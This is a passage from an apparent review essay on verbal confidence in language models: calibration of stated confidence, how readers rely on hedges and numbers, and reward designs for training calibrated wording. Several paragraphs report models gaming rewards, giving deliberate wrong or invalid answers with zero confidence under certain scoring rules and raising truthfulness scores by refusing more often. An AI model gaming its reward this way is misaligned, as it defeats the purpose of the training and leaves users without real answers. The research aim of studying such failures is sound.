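| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 82.5 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 27.4 | 39.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.4 | 69.2 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 47.9 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8 | 75.9 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 46.8 | 91.1 |

Accuracy rose significantly in four of the nine comparisons and fell significantly in one, so Proskurina and colleagues' conclusion that confidence rises without corresponding improvements in accuracy is true of only some of the comparisons. Stated confidence can also move closer to accuracy as it rises. On an easier set of science questions, Llama's stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4% while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%, so its confidence went from far too low to somewhat too high.

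The ECE of stated confidence improved in six of the nine comparisons, while the ECE based on option probabilities worsened in all nine. Zhang and colleagues instead found that stated confidence was less well calibrated in instruction-tuned models, with an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models. The studies used different prompts and tasks, so neither result can safely be generalised to instruction tuning as a whole.

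Qwen's internal and stated confidence both rose with tuning, but afterward they differed widely. The tuned model put almost all its probability on one option and was right 82.5% of the time, yet its average stated confidence was only 39%, so its answers would have looked very uncertain to a user.

Remarks unrelated to the question also affect stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues put short comments before the questions given to three models. Praise raised the average stated confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 out of 10, but criticism and irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised it. With each type of comment, the correlation between stated and internal confidence fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. The shifts in the average are small, but they support the idea that stated confidence partly depends on the style of the conversation. Telling the models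 to base their ratings on their own probabilities made no significant difference.

### Which internal confidence?

Researchers can conclude that a model's wording is unfaithful only if they have measured its internal confidence correctly. Token probabilities and sampling agreement can give very different values for the same answer. For example, a model might write a nine-token sentence giving the date of a treaty and assign a probability of 0.99 to every token except the year, which gets 0.5. The length-adjusted probability of the sentence is about 0.92, even though half of the model's repeated answers may name another year. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes this problem as being confident about each token but uncertain about the overall meaning.

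A model may also give the same wrong answer every time while assigning a low probability to its own words. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities might detect such errors when sampling can't. But *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that a low token probability may also reflect only variation in wording.

The choice of measure has a large effect on faithfulness scores. *MetaFaith* includes a comparison on PopQA in which the models got no instruction to hedge. Besides sampling agreement, the table shows the cMFG when internal confidence comes from the token probabilities of the whole answer, from the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, and from a number the model states:

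| Model | Sampling agreement | Token probabilities | Probability of "true" | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The four models look alike when internal confidence is measured by sampling agreement, but GPT-4o mini looks several times more faithful than the others when it is measured by token probabilities. Much of this difference probably comes from the scales. For a model that only makes plain statements, cMFG is the average internal confidence of the groups that contain answers, so a score of 0.13 suggests nearly all the values were close to zero. Token probabilities can get that low just because the method multiplies them over a whole answer. The formula printed in the paper is also one minus the probability,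 which measures uncertainty. If the team used it without reversing it, the low scores would mean the models were very confident.

The same problem affects one of the paper's main claims, that methods for improving calibration can make models less faithful. With one of these methods, SAR, the cMFG fell to between 0.10 and 0.17. But SAR estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to the relevant parts of an answer, so it seems to change the estimate of internal confidence and not the wording. If so, the low scores don't show that the wording got worse.

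A hedge that doesn't match a probe of the model's activations isn't necessarily unfaithful to the model's internal confidence, because the probe may mostly pick up how hard the question looks.

Asking the model for a number doesn't avoid the problem, because the number is another output that may not reflect internal confidence. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared the probabilities a model wrote with probabilities calculated from how likely it was to continue a text with various phrases. The calculated probabilities were seven percentage points more accurate on 200 test items. The model's token probabilities therefore contained information missing from its written numbers.

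### Where the measures agree

Those who think the phrases are unfaithful can reply that the choice of measure hardly matters when a model never hedges, because wording that is the same on every question can't follow any measure that varies between questions. This is a good argument about models that aren't told to hedge, and it holds for sampling agreement, which varied widely in these studies.

The argument is weaker for models that do hedge. Yona and colleagues found a weak link between hedging and sampling agreement. Zhang and colleagues found a weak link between stated numbers and option probabilities, and anywhere from no link to a moderate one between stated numbers and how much sampled answers varied in meaning. These results mostly show a loose connection, but they differ on its size and on whether instruction tuning strengthens it. The models' phrases may also not reflect internal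 confidence at all, since a model could produce a weak correlation by copying the way people hedge on difficult subjects, where its own answers also tend to vary.

### Changing the confidence itself

Zhang and colleagues describe their analysis as "diagnostic rather than causal", as are the other comparisons between wording and internal confidence. A better test would change a model's internal confidence and check whether its phrases changed too.

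Researchers could do this by training a model on invented facts, such as the birthplaces of people who don't exist. For half of these people, all the training texts would name the same town. For the other half, the texts would conflict. The researchers would also vary the wording separately, so that some texts stated the birthplace plainly and others used "probably". The two explanations then make different predictions about when the trained model will hedge:

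| Training texts | Wording of the texts | If phrases reflect internal confidence | If the model copies the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the same town | Plain | No hedge | No hedge |
| Name the same town | "probably" | No hedge | Hedge |
| Conflict | Plain | Hedge | No hedge |
| Conflict | "probably" | Hedge | Hedge |

Only the second and third rows distinguish between the explanations. Before looking at the phrases, the researchers would need to check that the model's repeated answers agreed for the first half of the people and varied for the second. They should also measure token probabilities, in case the training changed one kind of internal confidence but not the other.

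A more direct version would alter the model's activations while it answers, without changing its training. Researchers would look for a change that makes repeated answers more consistent, then check whether the phrases also get stronger, using random changes of the same size as a control. Steering the wording directly wouldn't test this, because it changes the phrase without changing the confidence behind it. If agreement between sampled answers rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and the model still wrote "probably" just as often, its use of that word wouldn't depend on whatever the agreement measures.

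## What readers do with confidence in words and in numbers

Even perfectly calibrated phrases help only readers who notice them, interpret them as intended and act on them. Researchers have measured whether people rely on an answer or check it, how likely they think it is to be right, and how much they trust the system. These measures can give different results. For example, someone may trust a chatbot more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

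### Relying on confident answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 prompts. The models date from 2023 and are long obsolete. With a plain prompt, they almost never expressed doubt. The paper's text reports confidence phrases of any kind in 5% of these answers, but its table reports 0%. When the prompt asked for such phrases, about 65% of answers included one. Averaged over all prompts except the plain one, 20% of answers had boosters and 14% had hedges.

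Answers with boosters such as "I'm certain" were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for hedged answers. The phrasing carried some information, but a reader who took "I'm certain" to mean near certainty would have been badly misled. Newer models separate right from wrong answers better when told to hedge, but under a plain prompt, most of those that Tao and colleagues tested in 2025 still gave readers little useful warning of errors.

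Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the openings of replies to hard trivia questions, without the answers. Participants relied on about 90% of the replies that began with expressions of certainty, about 90% of plain ones and about 10% of hedged ones. The differences were large partly because participants had only the opening to go on.

In a second set of experiments, participants played 50 rounds with feedback and saw the full answers. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. One agent used boosters only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, and participants who played with it made the right decision 97% of the time. During the first 20 rounds, a second agent used boosters for five wrong answers and a third used hedges for five right ones, but both were perfectly calibrated after that.

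With either faulty agent, a player who always followed the wording would have decided correctly in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75%. Players averaged 76% with the overconfident agent and 66% with the underconfident one. In the last 30 rounds, following the wording would have given a perfect score. Players with the underconfident agent recovered to 98%, but those with the overconfident agent reached only 86%. They relied on 9% of its hedged answers, so they probably made most of their later mistakes by not relying on confident answers that were now right.

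A few confident errors can therefore make people ignore good information later. But only 25 people played with each agent, and the team removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who misunderstood the phrases.

### Raters' dislike of hedging

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons in which raters choose the better of two texts. If raters mark down hedged answers, models can learn to avoid hedging even when it would help users. Zhou and colleagues looked for this bias in four public sets of comparisons:

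| Kind of phrase | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and boosters were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones, so they seem to have liked plain statements best.

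These differences are small, and the quality of the answers could explain them. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so raters may have rejected hedged answers because the content was worse. One of the four sets is synthetic, so it may not reflect human choices.

The researchers also tested a reward model, which learns from such comparisons to predict what raters will prefer. They gave it a question about a capital city, followed by only the opening of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Since the replies contained no answer, the hedges must have scored low because of their wording and not because of wrong answers. The raters' own preference against hedges may have been weaker than these scores suggest.

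People don't dislike all hedging. Judges in the *MetaFaith* study strongly preferred one style of hedged answer over another, so the bias against hedging in the older data may be partly a dislike of clumsy or excessive hedges.

### Hedges and boosters in other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on about 7,500 questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included five examples with expressions of certainty (boosters) and five with expressions of uncertainty (hedges). The models' phrasing still matched the patterns that linguists have documented for each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were hedges. Boosters made up 42% of its phrases in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

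The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three pairings: English with French, German or Japanese. (They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it.) Each person saw 30 openings in each language and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The table combines their decisions with GPT-4o's error rates, all in per cent:

| Measure | English | French | German | Japanese |
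|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers that were wrong | 19.0 | 23.7 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| Boosted answers that were wrong | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Boosted openings that people relied on | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |

Overreliance risk is the second row multiplied by the third. For Japanese, 0.149 × 0.789 gives about 0.117, so about 12% of the time a reader would rely on a boosted answer that is wrong. This assumes that readers are equally likely to rely on right and wrong boosted answers.

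The same bilingual people also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is routine in Japanese, so a hedge there may be weaker evidence of doubt. A developer who saw GPT-4o hedging more in Japanese might wrongly conclude that Japanese users were getting a stronger warning. But the team picked only five hedges per language from the models' own output, so those particular phrases could explain some of the difference.

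The risk measure leaves out hedged answers, which are central to the finding about Japanese, and ignores how often a model uses boosters. It can also make a lack of knowledge look like a problem with wording. In German, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong in 76.8% of its boosted answers and 77.0% of its answers overall, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Its boosters were uninformative, but rewording them would not have made its answers reliable.

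### Hedges in full answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without responses from a fictional AI search engine. When the responses used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", people were less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. They also answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some.

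Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. This doesn't show that first-person hedges work better, which would require a significant difference between the two kinds. The accuracy result is still some of the best evidence for hedging, because people made better decisions as well as becoming more cautious.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with the confidence that readers inferred. They measured internal confidence using the token probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Their 301 participants read each model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

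With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates were also worse than the models' internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The team calls the first shortfall the calibration gap and the second the discrimination gap.

The choice of questions may have inflated the calibration gap. The team included many questions on which the models were unsure, to cover both low and high internal confidence, and the models correctly answered only 50% to 63% of the questions in the final sets. People who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated the models' accuracy on these questions, however the answers were worded. This is less of a problem for the discrimination gap, because people who expect high accuracy overall can still rank one answer above another.

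In a further experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three levels of confidence and three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra text didn't improve accuracy. Adding detail to a hedged answer could therefore weaken the hedge, which supports the third view, that whole statements should be scored.

Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Better wording can therefore give readers information the model already has, which changing the values assigned to its phrases can't do. But the participants only estimated probabilities, so the result doesn't show that they would have checked the right answers in practice.

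### Confidence that nobody expressed

People also attribute confidence to AI systems that haven't expressed any. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how sure an agent seemed when it simply made a choice. In the first, participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The agent was supposedly either another person or a robot, but the researchers generated both agents' accuracy and response times in the same way.

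The robot's average rating was 54, against 46 for the person. The gap was about 9 to 12 points across the three experiments with this visual task. In one of them, the researchers described the AI as a computer algorithm and showed no picture of it. The gap was 4 points on a quiz about countries' populations. When the agents judged emotions from faces, the ratings did not differ significantly overall.

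The last experiment tested whether prior beliefs about ability were a possible cause. People first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The algorithms then performed equally well, but people still rated the previously better one as more confident (59 versus 55). Such beliefs can therefore raise perceived confidence, which would explain why the advantage for AI disappeared in a task where people may not expect machines to do better.

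This could affect calibration scores, because if a statement sounds surer coming from a chatbot than from a person, survey values for human speakers will understate how confident the chatbot seems. But the agents in these experiments made choices without any wording, so the gap might shrink when readers see an explicit phrase.

Thinking an adviser is confident is also different from believing it's right. In a separate experiment, Colombatto and Fleming let people change their own choice after seeing advice. When the advice disagreed with them, their odds of switching were about four times as high if it supposedly came from an algorithm instead of a person. The experiment didn't measure perceived confidence, so it can't show that perceived confidence caused the switching.

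### What people take "confidence" to mean

A developer could display a confidence rating next to the answer instead of relying on phrases. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such ratings in *When Should I Trust This?* with eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 more.

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a rating meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

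Readers should act differently on a confidence figure depending on what it measures. Suppose a chatbot gives five instructions for taking a medicine and shows "80% confidence". If that is the chance that the whole answer is right, all five instructions will usually be correct. If it is the share of the answer that is accurate, the reader should expect one of the five to be wrong. When researchers choose one meaning before they test calibration, the score doesn't show whether readers have the other in mind.

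In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. More people searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot provided.

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one conversation about a houseplant, a physics calculation or a drug dose. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble with a confidence rating, a list of sources, sources with matching confidence language, or no indicator.

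Participants rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence indicators at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for answers with low-confidence indicators. Even the low-confidence answers scored above the midpoint of the scale. The difference is small, and far smaller than the differences in reliance that Zhou and colleagues found, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. Participants here read a complete answer and didn't have to act on it.

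When the researchers then told people whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. The indicators may still be useful, because people need them before they know whether an answer is right, and many chatbot users never find out.

Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. It also fell further after high-confidence indicators than after low-confidence ones, and Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that low-confidence recommendations led people to reject accurate AI suggestions.

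### The case for numbers and the case for words

The main argument for numbers is precision. Readers disagree widely about phrases such as "realistic possibility", while "60%" at least gives everyone the same figure. Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, especially for health questions. Warren and colleagues also cite pre-chatbot experiments in which percentages improved people's performance or helped them adjust their trust. Numbers, which Rathi and colleagues didn't test, might also avoid the problem of Japanese hedges.

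A precise number is less useful if readers don't agree on what it measures. A short explanation, such as "about 8 in 10 answers like this one are correct", could help, but it would mislead readers unless the model's figures were calibrated. Windschitl and Weber found that context also affects how people react to percentages. Numbers don't prevent lasting distrust after confident errors either. Earlier work cited by Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with numerical confidence.

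The argument for words is that people already know how to act on them. Players learned to use a well-calibrated agent's phrases almost perfectly after about 20 rounds, and Kim and colleagues' participants gave more accurate answers when the system hedged in the first person. Words can also show which part of an answer is doubtful and why. A patient who reads "The dose is right, but I'm not sure about taking it with food" knows what to ask a pharmacist, which they couldn't learn from "80% confidence" for the whole answer.

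However, Rathi and colleagues found that readers' responses to a phrase depend on the language, and Zhou and colleagues found in *Rel-A.I* that they also depend on the speaker's other phrases. The evidence for words also comes mainly from comparing them with no hedge or with miscalibrated hedges, so it shows that words can help, but not that they help more than numbers would.

Warren and colleagues' experiment compared words and numbers directly. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot more when it expressed confidence as "high" or "low" than as a percentage, by about 0.13 standard deviations. But this figure averages over high and low confidence and over right and wrong answers, so a format that increased trust in every answer could score higher while making people more likely to accept errors.

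A better test is whether people's reactions to high and low confidence differ more in one format than in the other. The researchers found no significant sign of this for perceived accuracy. The two formats also may not have expressed the same levels of confidence, since some readers may take "low confidence" to mean more than 30%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either format is a better guide to which answers to check.

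### Testing the formats by people's decisions

Trust and confidence can rise while decisions get worse. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a study in which people with access to AI were right 9% of the time, compared with 27% for people without it. Only 3% of those with AI admitted they didn't know, compared with 44% of those without. Paying people for right answers helped only a little.

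To settle whether words or numbers work better, researchers should compare the decisions people make with each. The cost of a mistake matters here. Suppose 100 answers fall into three groups: 50 have a 90% chance of being right, 30 have a 70% chance and 20 have a 40% chance. Relying on a right answer earns one point, and checking an answer earns nothing. The table shows the expected score when relying on a wrong answer costs one point or four:

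| Answers relied on | Error costs 1 point | Error costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 48 | −30 |
| The 90% and 70% groups | 52 | 10 |
| Only the 90% group | 40 | 25 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

When an error loses one point, relying on an answer raises the expected score if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. Readers only need to notice the most doubtful answers, and relying on every answer scores just four points less than the best strategy. When an error loses four points, the chance of being right must exceed 80%. Readers then have to tell a 70% answer from a 90% one, and someone who treats "likely" and "very likely" as equally safe scores 10 instead of 25.

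Zhou and colleagues' game used the lower penalty, and its calibrated agent used boosters for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. The game therefore shows that words work well for simple choices, but it doesn't test the finer distinctions where numbers might have an advantage.

A fair experiment would give everyone the same answers with the same underlying confidence, shown as words, numbers, both or neither. The researchers would first have to match the phrases to the numbers, using readers from the same population. Participants would decide whether to rely on each answer or spend time checking it, with a small penalty for errors in some rounds and a large one in others. The experiment would need at least 50 rounds, because people take time to learn how a system behaves.

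Researchers should count wrong answers that people accepted separately from right answers that they needlessly checked. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages led people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. If numbers led to higher scores only when errors were heavily penalized, a chatbot could use ordinary phrases for trivia and add a percentage for drug doses. If showing both together worked best whether the penalty was large or small, the chatbot could always show both.

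## Can models be trained to choose the right phrase?

Developers already have written guidelines on how their models should express uncertainty. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Claude's wording is therefore compared with its internal confidence, rather than with accuracy as in OpenAI's ranking.

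Rules for expressing confidence only work if training rewards the right phrases, and raters' dislike of hedging suggests that ordinary training may reward the wrong ones. Metacognitive prompts, replacing phrases according to a fixed scheme and rewriting finished answers all leave the model unchanged. If a better reward makes the model's wording a useful guide to whether its answers are right, poor calibration is mostly a fault of training, but the problem is harder to fix if that improvement disappears on new tasks or in conversation.

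### Rewarding a match with accuracy

In 2020, Mielke and colleagues retrained a chatbot to adopt a confident or doubtful tone in response to control tokens, which are special markers in its input, without changing the content of its first answer. A separate predictor used the chatbot's activations to estimate the chance that the answer was right. If the estimate was above 0.375, the system called for a confident rewrite, and otherwise for a doubtful one.

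These are the results on 3,793 trivia questions, with the last two rows worked out from the paper's rounded percentages:

| Measure | Original chatbot | Steered chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Confident replies | 1,062 | 72 |
| Confident replies that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Right answers given confidently | about 145 | about 28 |
| All right answers | about 182 | about 193 |

Confident replies became nearly three times as reliable, but the steered chatbot no longer sounded confident in about 85% of its right answers. If we sort replies into confident and not confident, the AUROC falls from about 0.77 to 0.57. The 0.77 is inflated, because many of the unconfident replies gave no answer and so counted as wrong. The team had also chosen the threshold to make confident replies as reliable as possible, which favours a system that rarely sounds confident. The test questions came from the same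 trivia collection as the training questions, and each was asked on its own, even though the chatbot was built for conversation.

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For questions with a known answer, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing gets an average reward of 0.30 and admitting ignorance gets 0, so the model learns to guess. The reward is the same whether the model says it is 30% or 95% sure, so it does not discourage overconfidence.

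Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier term, which is the Brier score for a single answer with stated confidence q:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is the usual right-or-wrong reward. The new reward distinguishes replies that the old one treats alike:

| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% sure | 1 | 1.00 |
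| Right, 30% sure | 1 | 0.51 |
| No answer, 0% sure | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 30% sure | 0 | −0.09 |
| Wrong, 95% sure | 0 | −0.90 |

This is the same order as OpenAI's ranking. For the guess with a 30% chance, claiming to be 95% sure now earns −0.33 on average, while saying 30% earns 0.09. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is:

p² − (q − p)²

The second part is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. The first part grows with that chance, p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

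Some similar rewards can favor deliberate errors. If the reward consists of the Brier term alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell to zero. Another scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If it replaces the Brier term in the full reward, an honest guess with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.31 on average, which is worse than the zero for a deliberate error. In a toy prediction task, a model trained with this rule nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. On real questions it didn't resort to this, but its accuracy and calibration were slightly worse than with the Brier term.

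The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The team then tested it on six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
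| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. On new tasks, discrimination also barely fell, but the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The model had learned which answers were more likely to be wrong, but not how difficult an unfamiliar set of questions would be. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Two other models, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 8B, also had much lower errors on new tasks with the Brier term than without it.

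Part of the gain came from having the model analyze its doubts in writing before it stated a number. But a conventionally trained model that did the same still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA, so the reward mattered much more.

All these results concern confidence stated as a number, which the model wrote in a separate field after the answer. The reward did not depend on the answer's wording, so the model could still write "It's certainly Canberra" and then state a confidence of 40%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence stated during the model's reasoning, again using a Brier term.

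Developers could apply the same reward to phrases by giving each one a value from a survey of readers. Suppose an answer has a 65% chance of being right, and "certainly", "probably" and "maybe" stand for 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50. Their average rewards are 0.33, 0.42 and 0.40. "Probably" correctly earns the highest reward, but the gap between it and "maybe" is so small that training might not teach the difference reliably. The reward would discourage "certainly" much more strongly than "maybe". Training would also carry over any errors in the survey values, including errors from ignoring context.

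### Rewarding what the reader concludes

Another approach is to reward an answer for its effect on a reader, which requires no table of phrase values. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Like the third view, this definition covers everything in the text that affects a reader's confidence.

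Researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a commercial language model summarised them in one paragraph. The summary's confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. For example, if 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J as the answer and 5% named Blur, the summary would express strong confidence in Alt-J and mention Blur as a remote possibility. The researchers then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

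The second stage used reinforcement learning:

1. The team takes a trivia question with a known answer and turns it into an open request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. Llama writes the paragraph.
3. A simulated reader, made from smaller language models, lists the possible answers mentioned in the paragraph and gives each a probability.
4. Llama's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, less some penalties that keep training stable.

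Before penalties, the reward is −0.11 if the reader assigns the true answer a probability of 90%, and −3.00 if the reader assigns it 5%. The logarithm doesn't encourage deliberate errors here, because the reader has to forecast the true answer. A paragraph that makes no definite claims earns a poor reward because it leaves the reader with little idea of the answer.

People who read the trained model's paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The simulated readers' forecasts closely matched those of the human readers. The improvement also held on science and biomedical questions, but only simulated readers took those tests. All the readers had to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply best to users who depend entirely on the model.

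The hardest test of transfer was writing biographies of 500 people, a task absent from training. The trained model's claims were more accurate and better calibrated than those of the factuality-trained version. In a paragraph on Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer, it gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. It used "certain" only for the claim that he had a profound impact on the sport's cars. Band and colleagues attribute some of the higher accuracy to imprecise claims like this one, which are easier to get right.

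The paragraphs mixed percentages with phrases, so the results can't show how well the phrases would have worked alone. To score phrases in the biographies, the team gave the judging model a list of probabilities from an earlier survey of people. So even a method that rewards the whole text relied partly on the first view to check individual claims.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also train a model against a simulated listener, but the listener only accepts or rejects an answer. Their method works as follows:

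1. Mistral 7B writes ten answers to each of about 10,000 trivia questions.
2. The researchers remove the answer itself from each response, so that the listener, another copy of Mistral 7B, has to judge mainly by how sure the rest sounds.
3. They compare the listener's decision with the truth. Accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones rank equally high, rejected right answers come next, and accepted wrong answers come last.
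4. They train the model to make the higher-ranked response in each pair more likely and the lower-ranked one less likely.

The table shows how well the simulated listener's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how often each model gave no answer:

| Base model | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained for accuracy only | AUROC, LACIE | No answer, untrained | No answer, LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
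| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.8% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 13.2% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 12.9% | 32.8% |

Refusals may have inflated the gains, because a listener can easily reject a response that contains no answer. But the chat version of Llama 3 70B improved from 0.61 to 0.70 while still answering more than 95% of the questions, so refusals don't explain all of the gains.

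The researchers then had people accept or reject Mistral 7B's answers to questions they couldn't already answer themselves. People accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before the model was trained and 17 of 41 afterward. Their acceptance of right answers barely changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37. These counts give an AUROC of about 0.54 before training and 0.70 after, close to the simulated listener's 0.54 and 0.74.

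This is the best evidence in these studies that poor wording comes largely from training. The model's vocabulary stayed the same, but people found its answers much easier to judge after training had rewarded it for being understood. However, only five people took part, and they judged only one of the trained models.

The training also affected tone. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model answered "December", claimed 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that some users would find this off-putting. The trained model also added more detail to right answers, which made them more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can raise readers' confidence, so the added detail helps only when the answer is right.

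On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, Mistral's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 for a version trained on accuracy alone. The gain therefore extended to questions about misconceptions. However, a model can raise its truthfulness score by refusing to answer instead of hedging well. Mistral did refuse more often, which partly explains why its informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

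### Matching wording to internal confidence

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) change how much doubt a model expresses without retraining it. They collect questions that the model answers with a lot of doubt and others that it answers with very little. At each layer, they average the activations for each group and subtract the low-doubt average from the high-doubt average. The difference is a direction that makes the model's wording more doubtful when added to its activations as it answers, and more assertive when subtracted.

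They then set the amount of steering separately for each question, according to how far the model's repeated answers differ in meaning:

steering = uncertainty in repeated answers − doubt already expressed

The method rescales the uncertainty measured from repeated answers to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts the uncertainty expressed in the wording. The difference sets the amount of steering, except that negative values become 0 and large ones are capped. If the repeated answers give 0.8 and the wording expresses 0.2, the steering is 0.6. If the figures are 0.3 and 0.5, the steering is 0, even though the model is hedging too much. The method can therefore correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

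These are the averages over three sets of factual questions, in per cent. Before steering, nearly all the wrong answers were confident:

| Model | Confident wrong answers, before | Confident wrong answers, after | All wrong answers, after | Right answers, before | Right answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 35.4 | 45.3 | 43.4 |
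| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 64.1 | 62.9 |

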